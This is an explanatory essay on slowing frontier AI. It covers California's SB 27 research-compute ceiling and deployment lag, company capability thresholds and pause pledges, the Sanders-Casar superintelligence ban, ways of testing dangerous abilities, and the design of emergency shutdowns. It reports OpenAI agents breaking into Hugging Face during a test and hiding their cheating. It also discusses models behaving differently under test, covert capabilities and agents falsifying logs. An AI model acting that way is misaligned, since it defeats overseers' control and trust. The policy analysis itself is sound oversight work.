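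### From Amodei's essays to a California bill

The second kind of ceiling responds to a more specific fear, *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable ones, with little or no human input. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote two influential essays about it. In September, he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because models were helping to build their successors. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computers during a test. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could use a network of hijacked machines to take over the entire internet.

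Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He believes an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. He proposes placing outside evaluators inside each company with the same access as an employee, having democratic countries limit the rate of unchecked progress, and trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

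In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) turned this into principles for legislation, including "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". He still rejects stopping AI development altogether, calling it infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

Amodei also described two voluntary delays at Anthropic. After training a model that "advances the frontier", the company will wait 14 days before using it for research on more capable models, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. It had also delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model against theft and improve its alignment. Six weeks is a substantial delay if, as Amodei says, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.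 The 14-day wait is experimental and voluntary, so the company can shorten or drop it.

Between the two essays, on 18 November, California published a report recommending ways to strengthen its AI laws. It recommended a power to cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement and a power to order shutdowns, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state's Government Operations Agency wrote the report with advice from four outside experts and the state emergency office.

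On 7 December, state senator Josh Becker and Attorney General Rob Bonta presented a bill along these lines, SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act (White, *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*). Other legislators went further the same day with a package that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026).

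### What SB 27 would restrict

*Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, sets out the terms of a bill that would limit the share of a company's compute that goes into frontier AI research. This research includes training, experiments and running AI agents that do research. The bill would also impose a *deployment lag*, a required wait before a developer may use a new model for its own AI research. Several of the bill's most important numbers are still blank.

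| Provision | What the bill specifies | What it leaves blank |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Those that spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research, including pay, in the past 12 months and have trained a model above 10^25 FLOP | Nothing |
| Research ceiling | Applies from 1 April 2027 | The maximum share of compute |
| Deployment lag | Applies from 1 April 2027 to models above 10^25 FLOP | The length of the wait |
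| Fines | Up to $1 million or a share of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is greater, per violation per day | The share of revenue |

Only the Attorney General could enforce the law, by seeking fines or a court order, and it would carry no criminal penalties. From July 2027, the Governor's Office of Emergency Services could also slow AI progress in other ways or require companies to use a minimum share of their compute for safety. It would first have to make formal findings and consider less burdensome options, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*.

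Congress may prevent any of this from taking effect. The Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill that has not yet been formally introduced, would override state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

### A company that spends 80% of its compute on research

Suppose a company has a million H100 chips and uses 800,000 of them for frontier research and the other 200,000 for everything else, including serving customers. If California set the ceiling at 50%, the company would have to move 300,000 chips out of research. The table also shows a 20% ceiling, which *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) uses in an example. The table's last row assumes that the company's total compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the rate that Kumar and Manning estimated for AI companies as a whole.

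| | No ceiling | 50% ceiling | 20% ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for research | 800,000 | 500,000 | 200,000 |
| Chips for everything else | 200,000 | 500,000 | 800,000 |
| Time until research has 800,000 chips again | – | 4 months | 12 months |

A 50% ceiling would cut research compute by 37.5% at once, but the company's growth would make up the loss in four months. Its research compute would then rise as fast as before, though it would stay about four months behind where it would have been. A state that wanted a longer delay would have to keep lowering the ceiling. The ceiling could reduce the company's discoveries by less than it reduces compute, since the company would drop its least promising experiments first.

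The ceiling would affect companies unequally. One that already uses 60% of its chips to serve customers would not have to change anything under a 50% limit, while a rival with better research and few customers would lose a large part of its programme. The rival could comply by buying 600,000 more chips to serve customers, if it could afford them and find the customers.

### How the deployment lag works

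Under the lag, a company may sell a new model immediately, test it, train it further and use it for safety and security. It may not use the model to automate frontier research, or use the model's outputs to materially improve the design or training of frontier models. The lag restarts whenever the company changes the model's parameters.

The lag matters most once AI does most of the research. If a company needs a year to build each new generation of models, a 90-day wait lengthens the cycle by at most a quarter. If automated researchers cut the cycle to ten days, the same wait could make it ten times as long. These are upper limits, because the company could keep working with its previous model during the wait. Anthropic's 14-day wait would make little difference to a yearly cycle but could more than double a ten-day one.

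Lifland and colleagues like the combination because the research ceiling would slow companies down immediately, and the lag would prevent the sudden acceleration they fear would come later. They estimate that the bill could gain "quite optimistically, a year or so", roughly what the 20% ceiling achieves in the example above.

### Weaknesses that supporters see

Lifland and colleagues advised the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, and want the bill to pass, but they see many faults in it. Their biggest worry is the exemption for models trained with less than 10^25 operations. A company could do its research with a new small model instead of waiting to use a large one. They think efficiency is probably improving so fast that the small model would be better than the larger but older models available under a lag of several months.

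Lifland and colleagues' claim seems doubtful if the leading models really take 10^27 operations. A model just under the threshold would use a hundredth of that compute, and at the central rate of progress given earlier, better methods would take more than four years to make up the difference. They would be right if progress is now much faster, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute suspects, or if companies could train small models on the outputs of large ones. Removing the exemption, as they recommend, would resolve the question with little burden on small developers, because the bill covers only companies with billion-dollar research budgets.

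The bill also measures compute in operations and lets each developer choose how to count them. Suppose a company splits its chips equally between research and customers, and the research chips run at 40% of their top speed while the customer chips run at 20%. Research takes 50% of the compute if the company counts the operations its chips could perform, but 67% if it counts the operations they actually perform. The company would comply with a 50% ceiling only under the first method.

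Verification would also come late. Companies would have to publish regular reports on how they divide their compute, but independent checks would begin only on 1 October 2028, 18 months after the limits take effect, and until then the state would have no power to audit them. One of the AI Futures Project's forecasters thinks there is an even chance that AI will surpass human AI researchers by May 2027. If it does, the checks would start more than a year too late.

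Under the check Dean and Larsen describe, a company would log every job on its chips, including the chip-hours used, the type of chip and who started the job. AI systems and human reviewers would then label each job according to whether it could make models more capable. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it had labelled harmless, and an outside auditor would verify them. Dean and Larsen consider this basic version too easy to cheat, but argue that extra measures could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to mislead the auditor. Labelling is the hardest part, because research on making a model more reliable often makes it more useful as well.

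A company could also get around the ceiling by having start-ups do the research. The start-ups could use the company's newest models without a lag, and their research would not count towards its share. Lifland and colleagues fear that the company would then obtain the results. This would be hard to prevent without extending the law to the many small companies it does not now cover.

### Opponents' objections and the replies

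Opponents object that a ceiling delays benefits as well as dangers. Amodei himself writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would forgo useful abilities, but they would keep existing models available and allow specialised systems for medicine and other safe uses. SB 27 would sacrifice less, because its ceiling moves chips from research to customers. In the 50% example, the company would have two and a half times as many chips for everything except research, so people could use current models more while they waited for better ones. A halt lasting decades would sacrifice far more, and only someone who thinks superintelligence is very likely to be disastrous should accept it.

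Foreign competition is a stronger objection to SB 27. A California law can't restrict what a Chinese company does in China. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. By December 2026, Raschka put the best Chinese open-weight model only three months behind. If a four-month delay to American research slowed progress by four months, it could use up the whole lead. Amodei proposes slowing down while keeping export controls on China and seeking an agreement with it. Scher and colleagues propose an agreement with China as a founding member, which answers the objection only if both countries want to join. They concede that as of 2025 neither was worried enough to join.

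Companies that slow down together may also break antitrust law, which generally forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back their products. Amodei calls some forms of coordination "legally challenging" and says they would need government support. SB 27 largely avoids the problem because each company would be obeying a statute and wouldn't need an agreement with its rivals. A company that imposes a wait on itself, as Anthropic has, also needs no agreement, but it risks falling behind.

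In response to Amodei's call for federal legislation, Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that rules starting at 10^25 operations would burden small developers and give richer ones an advantage. SB 27 uses the same threshold, but adds a billion-dollar spending test that addresses much of his complaint. In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) responds to similar charges of favouritism by arguing that the meaningful restrictions would fall only on leading companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

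The most serious objection to the international agreement is that a government could turn its monitoring powers against critics. Officials would track chips, read training data and question scientists about their work. Scher and colleagues reply that governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict the publication of nuclear research, and that keeping the powers narrow and under the control of several countries would limit abuse. They also argue that the alternative is worse, because a superintelligence that obeyed its owners could give one to ten people unrivalled power.

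The comparison with nuclear inspection works for large data centres, but it weakens as dangerous training requires fewer chips. Inspectors can watch a few hundred buildings without intruding on ordinary life, but they could not do the same for every office with a handful of AI chips. SB 27 needs much less surveillance because it covers only a few very large companies. The logs Dean and Larsen propose would still record which customer account ran each job and, unless the customer had opted out of data storage, what was written. An auditor would need some of that information to tell whether a supposed customer was really doing the company's research.

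## Writing and testing a capability cap

Anyone drafting a capability cap has to name the ability, set a limit on it, choose a test, and specify what happens when a model exceeds that limit. AI companies, the EU and members of the US Congress have all written rules of this kind, but most of these rules leave at least one of the steps unfinished.

### How much help with a weapon is too much

A cap on a model's ability to help make biological weapons has to specify how much help is too much, because any model that knows some biology can help a little, as can a textbook. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, has two levels. A model reaches the lower level if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a chemical or biological weapon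 that could do catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher level if it can replace the world-leading specialist, one of perhaps a few hundred, whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon.

The word "significantly" still leaves the amount open. Koessler and colleagues would derive it from a limit on risk, and an invented example shows how. Suppose a regulator accepts an added risk of a successful attack of at most one in 1,000 a year. Suppose also that 1,000 people seriously try each year, and that each has a one-in-a-million chance without AI. If a model multiplies that chance by m, then

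added yearly risk ≈ 1,000 × 0.000001 × (m − 1) = 0.001 × (m − 1).

The risk reaches the limit when m is 2, so the cap should apply to any model that at least doubles a novice's chance of success. If only 100 people try each year, a model could multiply their chances by 11 before the risk reached the same limit. Nobody knows the real number of attempts, so the calculation can't determine where to set the cap, but a regulator who uses it has to state the assumptions behind the cap.

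The regulator also has to decide how to weigh harm against benefit, whether the cost of safeguards should matter, and how cautious to be when the estimates are poor. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to make these choices, though companies have mostly made them so far.

### How much automated research is too much

Company frameworks also cover AI systems that do AI research. Anthropic considers its threshold for such systems met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and the automation of research is a plausible main cause.

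Anthropic defines doubling the speed of progress as making two years' progress in one. If developers normally use three times as much compute each year and get three times as much out of each operation, a year's progress is a ninefold gain. A company would then need an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in one year to double its speed. This is much harder than doubling what each researcher gets done, because doubling the effort rarely doubles the progress.

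The table compares this threshold with those in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3, September 2025) and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill before the US Congress.

| Text | Amount of automated AI research that counts | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models could replace the whole research staff, or automation doubles the speed of progress | Heavier security work, logging of all critical AI development, alignment tests and an externally reviewed risk report |
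| OpenAI, "critical" level | Fully automated research, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | Models could do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at comparable cost | Strong security and a reviewed argument that use is safe |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research | Prohibition |

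Anthropic may be close to the threshold in its own policy. In early November 2026, METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the increase to the use of AI in research, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). This does not prove that Anthropic has crossed the threshold, which concerns a model's overall abilities and requires a comparison with the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much. Later that month, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had activated part of its policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026).

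A rule based on the speed of progress can only take effect late, because months of results are needed to show that progress has doubled. The company will have been using the models responsible during those months.

### Promises to pause

Company frameworks have weakened most in the last step, which sets out what happens when a model crosses the threshold. Anthropic's earlier policy listed the safeguards required at each capability level and included a commitment to pause, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The company dropped that commitment in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

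Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, it recommends that companies developing models that can help with known weapons make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet this standard itself but doesn't guarantee it. It promises to follow some of the industry-wide recommendations only when it is confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same.

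Anthropic argues that if one company pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. That is a real problem, and the same reasoning supports a law that binds everyone. But a cap that gives way for this reason is weakest when competition is fiercest, which is when a company is most tempted to cut corners. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic has basically given up hard barriers to release and will rely on arguments that it finds reasonable. He would still rather the company weaken its promise openly than break it quietly.

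Anthropic has also changed its threshold for automated research. In March 2025, it had a separate threshold for models that could fully automate entry-level AI research. In version 3.4, the corresponding test is whether models could replace the entire research staff, although the company concedes that adding earlier thresholds with lighter duties may be sensible.

OpenAI's framework similarly lets the company lower its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must publicly announce the change and still protect people better than the other developer does.

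On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). A company can evidently pause without a binding rule. But outsiders could not have worked out from the published policy when Anthropic would do so, and the company alone decides when to resume.

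### The European code

The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, singles out four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each one, a company that signs must define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that its model has not reached. It must also justify how it decides whether the risk is acceptable, and allow a margin for error. If the risk is unacceptable, the company may not go ahead with developing or selling the model until it has reduced the risk.

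This goes further than the pledge that 16 companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable. The European Commission can now check whether a company has set them and act if it has not. But each company still sets its own thresholds. Suppose one developer decides that a model is unacceptable without safeguards if it doubles a novice's chance of making a pathogen, and another sets the threshold at five times. A model that triples the chance would need safeguards only at the first company. The Commission could object that the second company's threshold is badly justified, but the code contains no numerical threshold for it to enforce.

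One advantage of letting companies set the limit is that they can revise it as tests improve. A legislature that had set it in 2023 would probably have done so with very little evidence.

### A ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026, would make it illegal to build or deploy a system that outperforms humans at most cognitive tasks. It would also ban any system with "sufficient capabilities to plan and execute the destruction or disempowerment of humanity", in the words of Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). An early summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, set a lower bar by covering systems that "match" human performance and systems that someone could easily modify to reach that level.

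Nobody says that a system of either kind exists today, so the bill's effect in the near future depends on its list of "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These are traits that could lead to superintelligence. According to Reason, there are six, and no one may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one. They include the capacity to

- automate or greatly accelerate AI research
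- get round restrictions to hack into computers
- give "uplift" to the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceive humans
- modify its own functions.

The last three come from Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

The bill would also immediately pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. Stan (2026) explains in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules, after which a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Developers would have to submit their plans before starting work and get approval before release. A person who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

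Reason argues that the bill would ban AI systems already in use, and the best evidence for this comes from the bill's sponsors. In their September press release, they said that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". The first ability is clearly one of the traits the bill lists. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), Sanders also cited an attack on Hugging Face when he announced the bill. More than a thousand OpenAI agents carried out the attack, and they had tried to hide their cheating. Their attempt to hide it looks like a capacity to deceive humans.

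Whether existing models can automate AI research depends on how much of the work "automate" covers. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to forecast AI progress at OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee in September that AI systems write almost all the code at the leading companies. He gave about even odds that they would automate the whole research process by the end of 2028 (Kokotajlo (2026), *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). Current models meet the definition if writing code is enough, but not yet if they must automate the whole process. Senior figures at several leading companies signed a statement, reproduced by Anthropic co-founder Clark, that those companies believe they could be close to automating all of it.

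Reason is therefore probably right about the text as written. The list names abilities but, apart from the word "greatly", sets no threshold for them. A model that can write a convincing villain can deceive people to some degree, and one that tutors chemistry can give a weapons designer some help. Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI systems and praised medical breakthroughs, so he presumably doesn't want to ban every model with a trace of these traits. But the criminal penalties also cover reckless violations, and a developer facing prison needs to know which models are banned. The ban on possession could also apply to anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model with one of the traits.

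The penalties could also discourage testing, because a developer whose test reveals a forbidden ability has found evidence of its own offence. Deliberately avoiding the test might also count as reckless, but legally protecting companies that test promptly and report what they find would remove the problem.

The bill is unlikely to pass in the current Congress, and some people who worry about advanced AI also oppose it. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, supports a federal AI agency and possibly a pause lasting years, but not a permanent, unilateral ban (Marcus (2026), *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*). The Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but asked for "a more measured approach".

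In November, Casar called for a "skinny bill" that would only forbid recursive self-improvement until people have better control of the situation, which he thought some Republicans might support. Representative Ro Khanna had already included a temporary ban on "recursive AI" in a wider bill, according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026). A narrower ban would not affect the novelist or the chemistry tutor. It would still need to define "recursive self-improvement", which the Sanders-Casar bill mentions once without defining. Anthropic's two criteria would be a reasonable starting point. California's SB 27 avoids the need for a definition by restricting the compute and the models that companies use for research.

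### Three ways to test for an ability

The cheapest test is a *benchmark*, a fixed set of questions or tasks with known answers. The *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting and colleagues, 2025) has 322 questions about practical problems in virus laboratories. Expert virologists with internet access correctly answered 22% of the questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 44% on the test. A developer can run a benchmark like this on every version of a model and compare the results. But answering a question about a failed experiment is very different from carrying out an experiment.

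In expert red-teaming, specialists spend hours or days trying to get dangerous help from a model and then judge how useful the help was. They can follow up on a vague answer or change tactics when the model refuses, which a benchmark can't do. But their verdict depends on their skill and patience, and they may find it hard to judge what would help a novice. These tests usually have no comparison group, so they don't show what the same people could have found with a search engine.

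In a controlled trial, researchers randomly give some participants a model and others only the usual sources, set everyone the same task, and compare how well the two groups do. A cap on weapons assistance is meant to limit the difference, called *uplift*. Trials are slow and expensive, and they can use only harmless substitutes for a real weapon.

All three methods test what a model can do. A conditional cap, which allows release with safeguards, also requires testing those safeguards. Anthropic's goal for this testing is unusually concrete. It wants its own testers to find more *jailbreaks*, or ways of getting round a model's safeguards, than all outside participants in its bug-bounty programme combined.

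### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports one of the largest trials so far, which ran between June and August 2025. Researchers randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. One group could use leading language models, and the other had to rely on the internet. Both attempted laboratory tasks that together resembled building a virus from its genetic material. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and the investigators did not know which group each participant was in.

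| Result | With language models | Internet only | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the core series of tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.76 |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |

The percentages in the first row represent four of 77 people and five of 76, so the difference is not meaningful. The group with language models did better on four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that access to a model made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models may therefore have made success somewhat less likely or more than twice as likely.

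The cap in the earlier example applies to any model that doubles a novice's chance of success. The best estimate is well below that threshold, but the interval extends above it. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is roughly a one-in-eight chance that the true figure is above 2. A regulator who had to prove the model too dangerous would lose, and so would a developer who had to prove it safe enough. The outcome therefore depends on who bears the burden of proof, and a cap that does not specify this is incomplete.

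A larger trial would help, but it would need about 320 people in each group, four times as many as took part, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%. Even then, it would measure only success at laboratory tasks. An attack also requires someone to acquire the materials, avoid the police and spread the pathogen.

The result is reassuring about the models of mid-2025. It also shows how badly a benchmark can mislead, since a model could outscore virologists on written questions and still make little difference to a beginner in the lab. The result is much less reassuring about the models of December 2026, which are far more capable. When a trial takes a summer to run and half a year to publish, developers will nearly always have replaced the models it tested by the time the results are out.

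### Why a test gives a lower bound

A model that passes a test has at least the level of ability tested, but one that fails may have it too, because the testers may have worded their requests badly or given the model too little time. Further training on a few good examples can also reveal an ability that ordinary prompting does not, and anyone with an open-weight model can do that training.

The number of attempts also matters. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task once in 100 tries. Testers who try 50 times have a 39% chance of seeing it succeed, so they will probably report that it can't do the task. An attacker who tries 500 times has a 99% chance of at least one success. Even 50 failures in a row are consistent with a true success rate of nearly 6%.

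Testers also can't try out tools that don't exist yet. A model that is harmless in March may become dangerous in September if someone connects it to better software for designing proteins, so one test before release is not enough. A benchmark can't distinguish between the strongest models once most of them score close to full marks, and a perfect score doesn't show how far a model's abilities exceed the test. Models may also behave differently during tests than in ordinary use.

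A benchmark score can therefore understate what a model can do while overstating how much it would help a particular attacker, as in the virology case. A drafter can allow for the understatement by setting the test threshold below the level that is dangerous. The EU's code calls for such a margin. Its width is a matter of judgement, because nobody has measured how much ability the test missed.

### An outside judge of the evidence

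Companies usually interpret these tests themselves, and they have a stake in the results. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) examines whether the company's models might cause a catastrophe because they are *misaligned*, meaning that they pursue aims their developers did not intend. The first of the eight claims in its argument is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which would let them do harm without people noticing. The report lists as limitations that these capabilities might be stronger than the company believes and might change suddenly as models grow.

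METR published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* in October 2026. Its best guess was that the risk was low as of July, as Anthropic had claimed. It based this view mainly on the models not being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less on the company's safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

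The most important part for a regulator is why the risk was judged low. If it is low because the models are limited, the finding becomes outdated as they improve, and a new model needs a new argument. Under Anthropic's policy, a developer can rely heavily on capability limits at first but is expected to provide stronger evidence later, such as proof that models lack any tendency to deceive or sabotage. METR's doubts suggest that such evidence was not ready in the summer of 2026, when Anthropic's research was already speeding up.

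The review also shows why an outside judge needs access to confidential material. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic thinks third parties should ultimately decide which developers have to make a case for safety and whether it is good enough.

### Learning of an ability only after training

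Even a perfect test can't be run until the model exists. By then someone could steal the model, and the company may already be using it internally. Under an absolute cap, a model that exceeds the limit is already a violation by the time it is tested. Sanders and Casar would have their new department supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence, but destroying a superintelligence is possible only if its owners still control it.

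It is easier to keep a model from learning a single ability than to remove that ability after training. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers filtered hazardous biology out of the training text of several small models. The models then withstood further training on 300 million tokens of the missing material, over ten times as much as models treated after training had withstood. But they could still use dangerous information if a user supplied it. Filtering also has to happen before training, so a developer who discovers an unwanted ability afterward may have to retrain the model from scratch.

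Developers can get earlier warning by forecasting from smaller models. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says the company accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. It also predicted how often the model would solve a set of programming problems. On another test, which asked models to judge a past bet without being swayed by its outcome, larger models had been doing worse until GPT-4 reversed the trend. Forecasts work best for abilities that improve smoothly and that somebody has thought to measure, and a dangerous ability may not meet either condition.

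A developer can also pause training at intervals to test the model. Anthropic's original policy called for tests at every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better methods. Suppose a company has tested a model trained with 10^26 operations and wants to train one with 10^27. If it tests at every doubling, it will pause at 2, 4 and 8 × 10^26 operations, and it can halt the run if the results rise too quickly. This catches gradual growth and limits how far a sudden jump can go unnoticed. However, much of a model's ability now comes from reasoning training at the end, as the comparison of GPT-4o and o1 showed, so testers would have to give each intermediate version a short course of that training to avoid badly underestimating its abilities.

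The third reply is to back the cap with a compute limit, so that nobody trains a model far larger than those already tested. Scher and colleagues rely on such a limit for this reason, and the Sanders-Casar bill's pause at 10^25 operations serves the same purpose. A compute limit is the only one of the three replies that works without a good test. It is also the bluntest, because it stops safe models along with dangerous ones, and it becomes less effective as developers learn to get more capability from less compute.

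Together, these measures would probably catch an ability that grows steadily with scale. They would be less effective against one that comes from a new training method, because neither the smaller models nor the compute total would reveal it in advance.

### One ability for defence and attack

Even if people could measure every ability in advance, a capability cap would still prevent some beneficial uses. A model that finds flaws in hospital software can help an intruder break in, but it can also help the supplier repair the flaws first. Koessler and colleagues count this dual use among the main difficulties in setting any limit on AI risk. A ban on the ability would take it away from both attackers and defenders in countries that enforce the ban, while attackers elsewhere would keep it.

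A conditional cap can treat attackers and defenders differently. Anthropic uses *classifiers*, programs that screen conversations for dangerous content, and exempts some trusted users from them, so a security firm can get help that an anonymous customer can't. But someone has to decide who is trusted, and a large software company will qualify much more easily than the two people who run a small hospital's computers. Narayanan and Kapoor's case for better general defences still applies to defenders who don't qualify.

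The objection is stronger for hacking than for biological weapons. A software attack stops working once the supplier has fixed the flaw and its customers have installed the update, so a few weeks' head start can help defenders a great deal. With a new pathogen, even a fast vaccine takes months to make and distribute, and few of the people working on treatments need instructions for making a virus more dangerous. A strict cap is therefore easier to defend for biological weapons, though the Sanders-Casar list treats the two fields alike.

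## Making an emergency shutdown technically possible

If the tests behind a capability cap miss a dangerous ability, people may have to stop the system once it is running. This need can arise before release, since OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. Lawmakers often call the means of stopping a system a "kill switch". *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji), a November 2026 guide from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares it to the safety systems that halt refineries and chemical plants in hazardous conditions.

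### What makes an industrial shutdown work

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), describes how these systems work. Engineers set a limit on a measured value, such as the pressure in a vessel, leaving a margin below the dangerous level. When a sensor reading passes the limit, a *trip* puts the plant into a safe state, where it normally stays until someone resets it. Reaching that state often only requires closing a valve or removing power. It is harder when a process would overheat if left alone, because the plant then needs emergency cooling, which itself needs power.

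The trip should be independent of the ordinary controls, so that one fault cannot disable both. It is usually automatic because people are unreliable in emergencies. HSE assumes that even in a well-designed system, an operator will typically fail to take the right action one time in 10, and at best one in 100.

Engineers also have to test the shutdown switch regularly, because a switch that is rarely used can break without anyone noticing. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* explains that the probability of a hidden fault rises until the next test. Suppose a switch has a 2% chance each year of developing such a fault. With yearly tests, it will be out of order about 1% of the time on average, and with a test every five years, about 5%.

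An explosion at a British fuel depot in 2005 shows how easily these protections fail. *Buncefield*, the COMAH Competent Authority's official account of the causes, reports that at 3:05 in the morning the gauge on a petrol tank stuck, as it had intermittently since August. A separate switch should then have closed the valves, but it needed a padlock to hold a lever in the working position. The installers thought the padlock was only there to prevent tampering and left it off, so the switch was useless after its routine tests. More than 250,000 litres of petrol escaped. Someone pressed the fire alarm, which started a water pump, and a spark from the pump probably ignited the vapour. The explosion injured over 40 people.

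An AI service lacks several of the things that make an automatic shutdown work, including a gauge that measures loss of control as directly as a fuel gauge measures petrol. A developer can count requests, unusual network connections or conversations that its filters flag, but it has to judge what they mean. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* predicts that control will be lost gradually in most cases. That would give people more time to notice, but no obvious point at which to set the limit for a shutdown.

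Independent sensors are possible but take some effort. An agent that can write to the computers holding its activity logs can falsify those logs, so a developer needs a second set of records on machines the agent cannot reach. A chatbot is in a safe state once it is off, because it then does nothing, but stopping an agent halfway through moving a hospital's records from one database to another may leave both databases unusable.

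Testing is the only part of emergency shutdown that is easier for an AI service than for a refinery. A large AI service runs many copies of a model at once, so its developer can switch off a few as a test while the others continue to serve customers. A refinery often has to stop production to test its equipment properly.

### Where someone can stop a system

Feldgoise and colleagues describe kill switches at several levels, from the software people use to the hardware underneath. Each level has one or more "owners", the organisations with the technical means to use the switch. An owner is not necessarily the company that developed the model. The speeds in the table are rough estimates for an owner that is willing and prepared to act.

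| Level | Who can act | Speed | What else stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| User access | The company offering the service | Seconds to minutes | The user's legitimate work |
| Model service | The developer, or a cloud company hosting the model | Minutes | Every customer's use of that model |
| Network | Cloud companies, data-centre operators, internet providers | Minutes for one address, but days if many companies must act | Other traffic on the same connections |
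| Chips | The cloud company or data-centre operator | Minutes, once someone has identified the chips | Other jobs on those chips |
| Data centre | Its operator | Minutes to hours | Every customer in the building |
| Grid power | The electricity company or grid operator | Minutes for the physical cut | Everything in the building that has no backup |

Speed and side effects also vary within a level. Blocking one network address affects almost nobody, while disconnecting a range of addresses may cut off thousands of unrelated customers. The right level depends on the incident. If a criminal is misusing a commercial chatbot, closing the account or blocking the address may be enough. If an AI agent has escaped without its developer's knowledge, several companies may have to act together, and broader disruption may be justified.

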